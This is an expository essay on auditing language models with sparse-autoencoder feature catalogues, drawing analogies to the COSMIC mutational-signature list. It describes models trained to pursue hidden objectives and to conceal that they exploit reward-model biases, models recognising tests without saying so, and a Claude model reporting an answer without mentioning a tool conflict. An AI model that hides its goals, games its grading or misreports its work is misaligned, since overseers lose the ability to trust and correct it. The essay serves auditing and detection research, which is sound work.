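In genomics, the reference profiles are fixed before fitting starts, so a sparsity penalty affects only how much of each one the program uses. With an SAE, the penalty also shapes the latents, because researchers apply it while training the dictionary. This can make a latent stop responding to some examples of its subject.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain this with the word "short". Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. The word contains both features, so an accurate description uses two latents with an activation of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. The dictionary could instead learn a "short" latent that points halfway between the two directions. A single activation of about 1.41 would reconstruct the word perfectly, with a lower penalty. The "starts with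 S" latent stays inactive on "short" because the "short" latent already supplies its contribution. In a TopK dictionary, this lets another latent activate in its place.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. It happens when one feature always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". In a simulation with four features, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only with another, the first feature's latent absorbed the second's direction.

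Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 of one SAE appeared to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", where latent 1085 activated instead. Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount to that direction. Suppressing latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, suppressing it no longer had much effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

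Because of absorption, an auditor can't conclude from an inactive entry that a feature is absent. A general "deception" latent might activate on most lies but stay inactive on phishing emails because a "phishing" latent has absorbed the deception feature in those cases. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on single latents to track deceptive behaviour.

FitMS contains a partial remedy. Some of its organ-specific signatures are mixtures, such as an ovarian one that combines SBS1 and SBS18, and the program lets users replace a mixture with the separate reference signatures. Maintainers of a feature catalogue could similarly record that latent 1085 contains some of the "starts with S" feature. An auditor would then add up the contributions from every latent that carries the feature, instead of reading only the latent named for it. This requires a separate estimate of the feature's direction.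 Chanin and colleagues got theirs from a probe trained on labelled words, and the probe also identified first letters better than any SAE did.

Researchers don't yet agree on whether better settings can prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's width or sparsity is not enough. Peng and colleagues got more encouraging results. Their general "a" latent stopped losing inputs to narrower latents once they allowed more latents to be active. However, in the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, allowing more active latents tended to produce latents that gave more false alarms, though they missed fewer examples.

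### Hedging between correlated features

Absorption requires one feature to imply another. If two features only tend to occur together, a dictionary too narrow to give each its own latent may mix part of one into the other's latent, which researchers call hedging.

Suppose a model represents deception and secrecy as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the dictionary has a latent for deception but none for secrecy. In the training text, secrecy accompanies deception 40% of the time. If the latent points only towards deception and activates at 1 whenever deception is present, its squared error is 1 when secrecy is also present and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.40. If its direction also includes 0.4 of secrecy, the error is 0.36 when secrecy is present and 0.16 when it is absent, an average of 0.24. Training therefore favours the mixed direction. If the weights that detect deception shift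 in the same way, a passage about a confidential password will partly activate the "deception" latent even though it involves no deception.

This resembles the compound of "pet" and "dog" described earlier, but that compound formed because too few latents were active at once. The fix there is to let more latents activate together, whereas a narrow dictionary needs more latents in total.

COSMIC has had to correct mixed entries. In its older list, SBS1 included some of the flat background that belongs to SBS5, and the two signatures of the APOBEC enzymes, SBS2 and SBS13, partly overlapped. Geneticists separated these signatures using more tumours and better software. Rustad and colleagues fitted the same myeloma samples with both lists. The newer list gave lower estimates for SBS1 and higher ones for SBS5. It also raised the estimates for MM1, whose profile had not changed, so correcting one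 entry can change the estimates for others.

To separate hedged latents, researchers need examples in which each feature occurs without the other. They could add passages with secrecy but no deception, such as sealed bids and medical records, and passages with deception but no secrecy, such as flattery.

### Latents that activate together

Sometimes several latents are active at once because each supplies part of the meaning. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such groups in GPT2-Small and Gemma-2-2b. Two independent latents that are each active on 1% of tokens should occur together on about one token in 10,000. Clarke and colleagues found many latents that occurred together much more often than independence would predict, and sorted them into clusters.

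One cluster of latents in Gemma responds to the word "of" in expressions of quantity. A central latent is active in every case, and others indicate which quantity is meant. One responds most to "some of" and another to "all of". Both are active for "many of", where the "some of" latent is stronger, and for "almost all of", where the "all of" latent is stronger. An auditor who looked only at the "some of" latent might mistake its weak activity in "almost all of" for leakage, but that activity is part of how the dictionary represents the phrase's meaning.

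Testing such latents one at a time could be misleading, since the others may compensate for the one the auditor omits. It makes more sense to omit the whole cluster or report its combined pattern. Similarly, geneticists attribute SBS2 and SBS13 to the same family of enzymes, and HRDetect combines several traces of failed DNA repair. The clusters became smaller and less common in wider dictionaries, so some probably reflect a shortage of latents more than how the model organises its features.

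Knowing which entries usually occur together can also improve a fit. In *Mutational signature refitting on sparse pan-cancer data*, Gilad, Przytycka and Sharan (2026) trained a neural network to learn these combinations from the exposures of thousands of tumours. The network outperformed earlier methods on tumours with few known mutations, and its advantage grew as the number of mutations fell.

This would be risky in an audit. The network was trained on exposures estimated by older software, so it may reproduce that software's leakage. Like FitMS, it also favours familiar combinations. An auditor might be looking for a model in which "helping the user" and "deception" are active together, but if that combination was rare in the program's training data, the program would tend to report a more familiar one instead.

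### What a "deception" reading would need

Suppose a catalogue's "deception" entry is active while a coding model generates a message telling a user that all the tests passed. The auditor has to find out whether the entry has been identified correctly, as with the platinum signature in a treated patient, or whether another entry has been mistaken for it, as with signature 3 in myeloma.

The auditor could start with an omission test, removing the deception latent and fitting the same activation vectors again so that entries such as secrecy, fiction or uncertainty can take over its share. Setting the latent to zero without refitting is not enough, because the other latents can't adjust and the error will usually rise whether or not the entry was needed. The new fit must keep the original limit on active latents, because without it some other combination could almost always fill the gap. If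 the new fit is nearly as good, the auditor has found only that deception is one of several possible explanations.

The auditor should also check how the latents were selected. SharedSAE can select latents jointly across several models. A deception latent that is strong in three models could then appear at a low level in a fourth, even if it would not have been selected when fitting the fourth model alone. As with the similar leakage between leukaemia patients, the remedy is to fit the suspect model separately.

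The next step is to look for evidence outside the dictionary. If the logs show that the tests failed and that the model had read the results, its statement was false and it had the information to report correctly. If the model never received the results, it may have guessed. A probe trained on the same activations can provide some support, but it isn't fully independent, just as HRDetect isn't fully independent of signature 3, which is one of its inputs. Intervening on the latent would show whether it affects what the model reports, but an effect wouldn't rule out a "fiction" feature, because the model could also use one to produce a false report.

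The auditor still needs to know how often the entry is active when nothing is wrong. Rustad and colleagues could measure this for the platinum signature because they had 47 patients who had certainly not received platinum drugs. An auditor would need a similar set of transcripts known to be honest, preferably on the same kinds of task. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain deception. If the entry is active in all 10 and in 21% of the honest ones, the rate at which mmsig's basic fit wrongly found the platinum signature, it would flag about 218 transcripts, and only about one in 22 of them would contain deception.

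Any reported rate should come with a range, which the auditor could get by resampling whole transcripts. Resampling individual tokens would make the range too narrow, because tokens from the same conversation are not independent. Repeating the analysis using dictionaries trained with other random seeds would show how much the rate depends on the dictionary.

An average over a long transcript can also hide brief activity. Maura and colleagues could not see AID's direct effect on antibody genes in the whole genome, where other mutations swamped it, but saw it clearly when they examined only those genes. The auditor should examine the sentence in which the model reports the results separately. If the deception entry is inactive there, narrower entries, such as one for fabricated test results, may have absorbed it.

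Finally, the catalogue may have no entry for what the model is doing. When a signature was missing, most of the programs that Medo and colleagues tested assigned its effects to other entries. A dictionary could similarly describe an unfamiliar feature as a mixture of "deception" and something else. The omission test can't rule this out, because the "deception" entry might be needed only as the closest available substitute. The auditor would also have to examine the residual.

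## Auditing a new model against a reference set

When a laboratory fits COSMIC's signatures to a tumour, the mutations left over may come from a process that nobody has catalogued. Auditors of language models can examine a similar remainder using the reference feature atlas that Wu and Che described in July 2026. Researchers label a set of features once, using models they have already studied, and then describe each new model in terms of those features. A separate dictionary covers whatever the labelled features miss, and auditors search it for anything specific to the new model.

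### Building the atlas and attaching a model

The atlas begins with a panel of models that all read the same text. At each matched position, one encoder, E, takes the activation vectors of every panel model and produces a single list of latent activations, z. Each model m has its own decoder, Dₘ, which rebuilds that model's vector from the list. For a panel of four models,

z = E(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄)

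x̂ₘ = Dₘ z

Only a small number of latents may be active per token, as in a TopK dictionary, although here the limit applies to the average over a batch of tokens. Training minimises the total unexplained variance of the four models:

U(x₁, D₁z) + U(x₂, D₂z) + U(x₃, D₃z) + U(x₄, D₄z), where U(x, x̂) = |x − x̂|² / |x − x̄|²

and x̄ is the model's average activation vector. Dividing by the variance stops a model with large activations from dominating the total.

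Researchers then label the latents. For each one, they store the passages on which it is most active, a language model's description of it, and a measure of how heavily each panel model's decoder relies on it:

aₘⱼ = log(|dₘⱼ| / τₘ)

Here dₘⱼ is model m's direction for latent j, and τₘ is the median length of that model's directions. Wu and Che call the full expression the model's support for the latent. A value of 0 means the direction has a typical length for that model.

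To audit a new model (the target), the auditor keeps the encoder and the labels unchanged. The auditor runs the panel and the target on the same neutral text, then fits a decoder Dₜ that minimises U(xₜ, Dₜz). This is ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, so it needs little data. One of Wu and Che's fits used 300 documents, which gave 52,622 matched positions. The fit gives the target its own direction for every latent in the atlas.

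The auditor then subtracts the reconstruction from the target's real activations,

r = xₜ − Dₜz

and trains an ordinary SAE on r. The latents in this residual dictionary are new, so the auditor has to label and test them in every audit.

Suppose the atlas has a single latent, with an activation of 1 on any passage about desserts. The target model's vector is (2, 0) on ordinary dessert passages and (2, 3) when the model promotes a brand, as its developers secretly trained it to do. An auditor who fits the decoder on ordinary passages gets the direction (2, 0). The residual is then (0, 0) on ordinary passages and (0, 3) on promotional ones, so the second dictionary has only the promotion to learn.

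If half the passages used for the fit contained the promotion, the best direction would be (2, 1.5). The residual would be (0, −1.5) on ordinary passages and (0, 1.5) on promotional ones, so the atlas would absorb part of the hidden objective. Wu and Che avoid this by fitting the decoder on neutral text only.

### Leaving one model out

Wu and Che used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained two atlases of 65,536 latents, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, and then attached the missing model to each. Because each atlas included the model missing from the other, readers can compare how well the method described the same model when it was part of training and when it was attached afterward.

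| Model | Unexplained variance, in the panel | Unexplained variance, left out | Extra prediction error, in the panel | Extra prediction error, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

The last two columns show how much worse the model predicts the next token when the atlas's reconstruction replaces its activations. On a related measure, the change in Qwen's predictions was about seven times as large when Qwen was left out. Wu and Che conclude that much of Qwen lies outside what the other four models cover.

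In the table, leaving a model out raised the unexplained variance by 0.24 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen, so by that measure Qwen differed from its panel no more than Mistral did. But the information the atlas lost mattered much more to Qwen's predictions. Wu and Che note that a few dimensions with extremely large values were the hardest to reconstruct, especially in Qwen. Errors in those dimensions could explain some of the damage even if Qwen had no unfamiliar features.

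Part of the loss also comes from fitting only a decoder. Ognev and colleagues reconstructed new models much better when they fitted an encoder as well.

The residual is therefore large, and much of it probably consists of ordinary features. Even in the panel models, 31% to 53% of the variance was unexplained. A feature that all five models share, but that is too rare to be among the 65,536 latents, would end up in every model's residual. Wu and Che describe residual features as outside the panel's coverage "by construction". These features are outside the atlas, but the panel models may still have them. To check, an auditor could train residual dictionaries for the panel models too and discard any features they share with the target's.

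The size of the residual in the main experiment is also unclear. For a version of Mistral with a planted objective, Wu and Che report an unexplained variance of 0.117 on neutral text, compared with 0.59 in the table. The 0.59 figure weights every dimension equally, so 0.117 may be an overall figure dominated by a few very large, predictable dimensions.

### What an active entry shows

An active entry directly shows only what the panel models represent. If one of the target's answers contains a lie, an entry for deception may be active because Llama and Gemma detect the lie, even if the target didn't represent deception while writing it. In that case, the reconstruction will still include the entry's contribution, and the error will appear in the residual with the opposite sign. An auditor who treated the active entry as a finding about the target could be as wrong as the researchers who found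 signature 3 in myeloma.

Wu and Che therefore ask for further evidence. They accept a behavioural match, a response to intervention, or support from the target's decoder.

Decoder support is the weakest of these, because it describes the target's average use of a latent on neutral text and not its use in the suspicious answer. The regression can also underestimate it. The fit with 52,622 positions had to find directions for 65,536 latents, so the penalty on large coefficients did much of the work. For a single latent that doesn't overlap with others, ridge regression shrinks the true direction d to

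d × S / (S + λ)

where S is the sum of the latent's squared activations in the fitting text and λ is the size of the penalty. Wu and Che's validation procedure chose a λ of 1,000. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 whenever it is active. If it is active at 1,000 positions, S is 25,000 and the fit keeps 96% of the direction. If it is active at only ten, S is 250 and the fit keeps 20%.

A deception entry could thus look weak in the target only because the neutral text contained few lies. Wu and Che suggest that weak support for a safety-related entry can indicate a missing or altered safety mechanism, but an auditor should first check how often that entry was active in the fitting text. Their published examples also give reason for caution, because Qwen's support was low for an entry on violent and illegal requests (0.16) but even lower for one on hybrid technologies (0.09).

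Intervention gives better evidence. Wu and Che found latents that distinguished refusing a harmful request from complying with it, then added each target model's directions for ten of these latents to that model's activations. Mistral's refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts rose from 28% to 58%, and Qwen's from 74% to 98%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless prompts. Each model was attached to an atlas built without its activations, so some entries seem to keep their causal role in a new model.

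### Three planted objectives

Wu and Che tested the residual dictionary by planting objectives in both held-out models with LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. One LoRA made the model promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. Another made it argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, the ancient theory that planets move in circles upon circles, and a third made it advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster in its answers. The models pursued these objectives on prompts meant to elicit them, but not on matched control prompts.

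For each modified model, Wu and Che fitted a new decoder on neutral text and trained a residual dictionary of 4,096 latents on the model's answers to both kinds of prompt. They then ranked the latents by how much more active each was in the answers that pursued the objective. A latent for the planted objective came first in all six paired runs (three training seeds for each of the two models). In the dessert case, top-ranked latents activated on phrases such as "signature mousse cakes".

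On Mistral, they compared this with a separate SAE for the modified model and with a crosscoder trained jointly on that model and Llama.

| Method | Average rank of the planted objective | Median activation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder | 9 | 10.7 |
| Atlas with residual dictionary | 1 | 8.5 |

The activation ratio compares the activity of each method's top six latents in the objective answers with their activity in the controls. The older methods separated the two kinds of answer at least as well as the atlas, so the atlas's advantage is its ranking. The better ranking saves some effort, but an auditor would probably have found the objective by reading the first 20 or so labels from any of the three methods.

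The choice of training text may explain part of the advantage. In the Mistral dessert case, the residual dictionary was trained on 17,056 positions, of which 9,991 came from answers to prompts that elicited the objective. The other two methods had the same number of latents but were trained on 400 million tokens, which presumably covered far more subjects and left fewer latents for a dessert brand. A fairer comparison would train an SAE of the same size on the target's full activations from the same answers. If that SAE also ranked the objective first, the atlas would have contributed little to the result. Wu and Che also didn't rerun the older methods on Qwen, so the comparison covers only one model family.

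To test causation, they subtracted the combined directions of the six top latents from the model's activations at every step while it wrote. Averaged over the objectives and both models, the share of answers that pursued the objective fell from 1.0 to 0.588 at a strength of 14, to 0.05 at 15 and to zero at 16. Subtracting the directions only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64.

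The control answers stayed at zero, but they had never contained the objective, so this doesn't rule out general damage. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and an answer that is generic enough wouldn't mention Lunaria Mousse. Subtracting random directions of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific.

The more basic limitation is that these objectives were not well hidden. The modified models pursued them on every test prompt, so anyone who read the answers could have noticed. The auditor also had to know which prompts to use. The experiment shows that the method can locate the internal source of a known behaviour, but not that it can discover an unknown one.

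### Political framing and the choice of panel

Wu and Che also examined Qwen without planting anything in it. They trained residual dictionaries for Qwen and Mistral on neutral web text and compared 96 answers on political subjects with 96 on neutral institutional ones. In both models, the atlas entries that stood out concerned public order, civil liberties, media regulation and elections. Qwen's residual dictionary also had a cluster of latents for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that gave individual rights less weight.

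Suppressing this cluster lowered Qwen's refusal rate on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, it lowered the share of answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 questions on mathematics, code, recipes and the weather hardly changed.

Those controls show that Qwen could still do unrelated tasks, but not that the effect was specific to this framing. Both rates started at 100%, so anything that disrupted Qwen's political answers could only lower those rates. Political questions that Qwen answers neutrally would make a better control, but Wu and Che found none.

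Mistral's residual also had a political cluster, covering subjects such as denying permits for protests, so what distinguishes Qwen is the content of its political latents rather than their presence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why such comparisons matter. It points out that SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, much as standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish in the brain-scanning study that gave the paper its title. It argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. For a residual finding, the obvious alternative is that the same procedure would produce an equally striking list for an unremarkable model.

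The finding also depends on which models are in the panel. Wu and Che describe the four reference models as Western-trained and say that a panel with models closer to Qwen might account for the same framing. The cluster would then disappear from the residual even though Qwen had not changed.

The opposite problem, in which a model appears normal because it shares a fault with the whole panel, is more dangerous. If every panel model flatters its users or recognises safety tests, the atlas will include those features and they won't appear in the residual. Geneticists avoid the equivalent mistake by reporting exposures to SBS1 and SBS5 even though both occur in all human cells. Auditors should likewise check the new model against the atlas entries for known risks, whatever the residual contains.

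### Crosscoders with latents for one model

A crosscoder compares two models directly, so its users don't need to assemble a panel. In the standard design, both models' activations determine one set of latents, and each model has its own decoder. Researchers look for latents whose vector is long in one decoder and short in the other.

Training favors features that both models have, which makes features that only one model has harder to find. Suppose a feature appears on 1% of tokens, and a latent for it removes one unit of error each time. The latent reduces total error by 0.02 units per token if both models have the feature, but by only 0.01 if one does. When latents are scarce, training therefore uses them for shared features first.

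Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some latents for each model:

x̂₁ = P₁ a₁ + S₁ c

x̂₂ = P₂ a₂ + S₂ c

Here c holds the shared latents, while a₁ and a₂ hold the latents reserved for the first and second models. The P and S matrices contain the latents' directions. A reserved latent can't reduce the other model's error, so it is no longer selected for how well it reduces the error of both. Its activity also depends only on its own model, so it is better evidence about that model than an active atlas entry is.

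On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders did. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it treated as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety work, because further tests can remove a false positive but can't recover a feature the method missed.

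They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B and, separately, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. They reserved 5% of the latents for individual models. To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they fitted a linear map between the two models, used it to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other, and steered each model with its version of the direction. A language model then judged how similar the effects were.

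Qwen's reserved latents included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Steering with each latent had the expected effect in its own model and almost none in the other. GPT-OSS had a latent that controlled refusals over copyright. When Jiralerspong and Bricken turned it up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier research had led them to expect the political latents but not the copyright one, so the copyright latent is better evidence that the method can find something new.

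Most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening. When they trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder with three seeds, the broad Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two. They also caution that an exclusive latent concerns how a model represents something. For example, Llama contains information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions even if it has no matching direction.

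The Qwen results give Wu and Che's political finding some support, since a different method found related content in a later Qwen model. But a crosscoder identifies only what a model has that one other model lacks, and each new pair needs a new dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million matched positions. Their preliminary attempts to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version also ran into difficulties. This gap is serious for auditors because developers could easily introduce a hidden objective through fine-tuning.

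### An auditing game with a better-hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a harder test, in which auditors investigate a model that conceals its goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model in their version was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

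An auditor can easily notice when a model writes an odd recipe. It is harder to discover that the recipe and the model's other odd outputs share a cause, that the model is exploiting what it believes are known errors in its grading.

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the game into a test for automated auditors, which are language models with tools for questioning and examining a target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the invented documents. The agents may have used the first SAE mainly to search for incriminating text, by finding a latent that activated on the fictional study.

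Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE only on general text. It helped agents find latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Access to the SAE didn't reliably raise the agents' success rate in any condition tested.

A catalogue of SAE latents would probably have no entry for a goal as peculiar as this one, because its maintainers would train the dictionary before the suspect model existed. A residual dictionary might do better, because the auditor trains it on the suspect model, but it could also learn a separate latent for each of the 47 quirks and none for their cause. Running the atlas on this model would be a much more informative test than Lunaria Mousse.

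Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours in 14 categories. The benchmark's automated auditor did best with tools for studying only a model's output, although tools for examining its internals could help. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. Any test of a catalogue should include both kinds of model and compare an auditor who uses the catalogue with an equally skilled one who works only from the model's answers.

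### Why a catalogue might be the wrong investment

Several leading teams have moved away from the kind of work a catalogue would need. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress on them. The team had already published negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks, which test a dictionary's practical uses rather than how well it reconstructs activations.

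Such results matter because a catalogue entry must be useful enough to justify the work of labelling and testing it. If auditors already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, they can train a probe for it. In the first-letter tests by Chanin and colleagues, a probe did better than every SAE. The remaining argument for a dictionary is that it can reveal something auditors didn't know to look for, but it didn't do so in the auditing game.

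The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer another way to look for the unexpected. If V is the copy of the model that describes an activation vector x, and R is the shortened copy that rebuilds the vector, training minimises

|x − R(V(x))|²

Both copies first learn from summaries that another model writes, because without this step the descriptions can turn into gibberish. V then learns by trial and error, earning a higher reward the more accurately R rebuilds the vector. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

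In the auditing game, agents with this tool could identify the root cause even without access to the target's training data. For example, an agent might notice chocolate in a recipe, then find the behaviour described as a known reward-model bias in the descriptions of the model's activations. Because V began as a copy of the suspect model, it may have drawn the fictional study from its own weights rather than from the activations. This would still help an auditor find the cause, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model represented at that moment. Success also depended on the layer, as descriptions from systems trained on a later layer included specific biases but not the reward models behind them.

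The method also helped with a real problem in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An auditor with a fixed list of entries might have seen the "Russian" entry become active, but the descriptions also suggested why it was active.

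Anthropic's shift towards near-term safety work fits this pattern. Lindsey explains that the company increasingly needs to investigate real incidents, such as its models' attacks on computer systems, and that these investigations often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving workable. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

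### Why free text still needs fixed terms

Written descriptions are hard to count, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to judge them when measuring how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They generated a description for each of 50 random tokens from each answer, and the judge checked whether any description showed awareness of being evaluated.

It was difficult to distinguish real awareness from a description of the task. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted as awareness, but a remark that a question followed the format of an Indian chemistry exam did not. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time.

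The grader's instructions define "evaluation awareness", much as a catalogue entry would, and the published tests show how far to trust the measurement. The grader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated that 4% as a rough level of background noise and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

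If another company wrote its own instructions, its rates would not be comparable with these. Each system also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the wording of its descriptions could change from one release to the next even when the underlying feature stays the same.

Free-text descriptions also need checking, because they make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true. Other methods of turning activations into words have similar faults. Anthropic described an improved version of one such tool in October 2026, and much of the improvement came from discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words.

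Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the readings for evaluation awareness by changing how likely the model should be to suspect a test. Steering it towards or away from that suspicion moved the measured rate in the expected direction. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. A catalogue could record these checks for each term, as COSMIC records the experiments behind a signature.

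SAE latents were also useful for checking the descriptions. In one case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers confirmed this with SAE latents. They traced the reported answer mainly to a latent for numbers ending in 91, which was already active while Claude read the question.

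Latents also take much less compute to run. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens per activation, which makes it impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Describing only a sample of tokens can miss important information. In a test designed to elicit blackmail, descriptions of 50 random tokens showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed in writing. An auditor could instead run a few well-tested latents or probes over every token and generate written descriptions only for the passages they flag.

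This supports maintaining a modest number of terms that auditors use repeatedly, such as evaluation awareness, each with a definition, known error rates and several ways to measure it. It gives much less reason to label all 65,536 latents in an atlas.

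## Revising, versioning and maintaining the catalogue

An entry that passes every test now may later turn out to be two entries, a duplicate or an artefact. Geneticists have been correcting their list of mutational signatures since 2013, and they have kept a good record of what they changed and what went wrong.

### From 22 signatures to six classes of mutation

COSMIC published its first 22 substitution signatures in August 2013. The second version, *Signatures of Mutational Processes in Human Cancer* (2015), is still online and contains 30 signatures derived from 10,952 exomes and 1,048 whole genomes. Version 3 used nearly twice as many exomes and more than four times as many genomes, and it gave doublet changes and indels their own series of identifiers.

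| Version | Date | Substitutions | Doublets and indels | Copy number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2013 | 22 | – | – |
| 2 | March 2015 | 30 | – | – |
| 3 | May 2019 | 67 | 28 | – |
| 3.1 | June 2020 | 72 | 29 | – |
| 3.2 | March 2021 | 78 | 29 | – |
| 3.4 | October 2023 | 86 | 43 | 25 |

The table combines COSMIC's release notes with counts from Medo and colleagues and from *BASCULE* (Buscaroli, Sadr and colleagues, 2026). From version 3 on, the substitution counts include 18 or more possible artefacts, so they are higher than some published totals. Version 3.6 (May 2026) also covers large genome rearrangements and changes to RNA, and a separate collection holds signatures from laboratory experiments.

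Many of the changes are additions. Version 3.1, for example, added SBS88, the mutation pattern left by colibactin, a toxin that some gut bacteria make. Some old profiles turned out to be impure, like the SBS1 with its flat background, and COSMIC replaced them with sharper ones under the same number. When one signature proved to be several, COSMIC kept the number and added letters, so signature 17 became SBS17a and SBS17b.

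An entry's status can also change while its profile stays the same. In 2015 COSMIC stated that its list contained only validated signatures, but the list included signature 27, from kidney cancers, which is now named SBS27 and has been rejected. By contrast, signature 30 had no known cause in 2015, and the release notes for version 3.2, COSMIC (2021), report that experiments had since traced it to a repair failure caused by mutations in the gene NTHL1.

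COSMIC keeps the numbers of split and rejected signatures, so the highest number doesn't show how many signatures the list contains. COSMIC's *SBS111* (2026) is a page in a list that had 86 substitution signatures three years earlier. Keeping the old numbers is worth the untidiness because a reader can still look up signature 27 when a 2015 paper mentions it.

### How SBS40 became three entries

SBS40 was a flat signature found in many cancers. A study of a large number of clear cell kidney cancers had enough data to split it into three components, which COSMIC added in version 3.4 as SBS40a, SBS40b and SBS40c. Together they reproduce the old profile with a cosine similarity of 0.96, while SBS40b alone has a similarity of 0.88 to it, according to COSMIC's *SBS40b* (2026). COSMIC's *SBS40a* (2025) reports a similarity of 0.91 between SBS40a and the old profile.

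These numbers sound closer to 1 than they are. If the old profile has length 1, the part of it that a new profile misses has length

√(1 − cos²)

which is 0.28 for the three together and 0.47 for SBS40b alone. Yet 0.88 and 0.91 both clear the common matching cut-off of 0.80. A laboratory that had extracted SBS40a and another that had extracted SBS40b could both have reported SBS40, and neither would have noticed a disagreement.

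Splitting SBS40 was useful because its components behave differently. SBS40a can account for mutations in many types of cancer, but COSMIC lists SBS40b only in clear cell kidney cancer. Its activity there is higher in populations where the disease is more common and in patients with signs of reduced kidney function. A single SBS40 would have blurred these associations by mixing in mutations from the other components. The causes of SBS40a and SBS40b are unknown, and COSMIC's records list no replication for either, so the division rests on one study for now.

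Letter suffixes make it easy to translate new results into the older categories, but not the reverse. If a new analysis attributes 600 of a tumour's mutations to SBS40a, 300 to SBS40b and 100 to SBS40c, the total is roughly what an older analysis would have attributed to SBS40. But an older report of 1,000 mutations from SBS40 doesn't show how many belong to SBS40b. To find out, someone has to refit the tumour's 96 counts.

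### The same tumours under two lists

The toy tumour shows how correcting one entry can change the result for another. Its counts, (85, 50, 15), came from 100 mutations from A = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and 50 from B = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Suppose an older catalogue had the correct B but a slightly contaminated A, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Fitting the tumour with that catalogue gives 117 mutations from A and 33 from B. The fit is perfect, so the analyst can't detect the error from it. When the maintainers correct A, B's exposure rises from 33 to 50, although neither B's profile nor the tumour has changed.

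The same thing happened to MM1 when Rustad and colleagues switched from version 2 to the newer list for their 82 myeloma samples. The switch also raised the share of SBS18 and lowered the shares of SBS2, SBS8 and SBS9. The newer profiles reconstructed the tumours better, which is a reason to trust them more. But a hospital that followed a patient across the version change would have seen a shift with no biological cause.

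Some of these shifts crossed a threshold. With its flat background removed, SBS1 fell below the 6% threshold in more samples, so two of the three programs wrongly reported it as absent. Both programs had been tuned for the older list. Thresholds are therefore part of the version too, and maintainers who change the profiles should check whether the usual ones still make sense.

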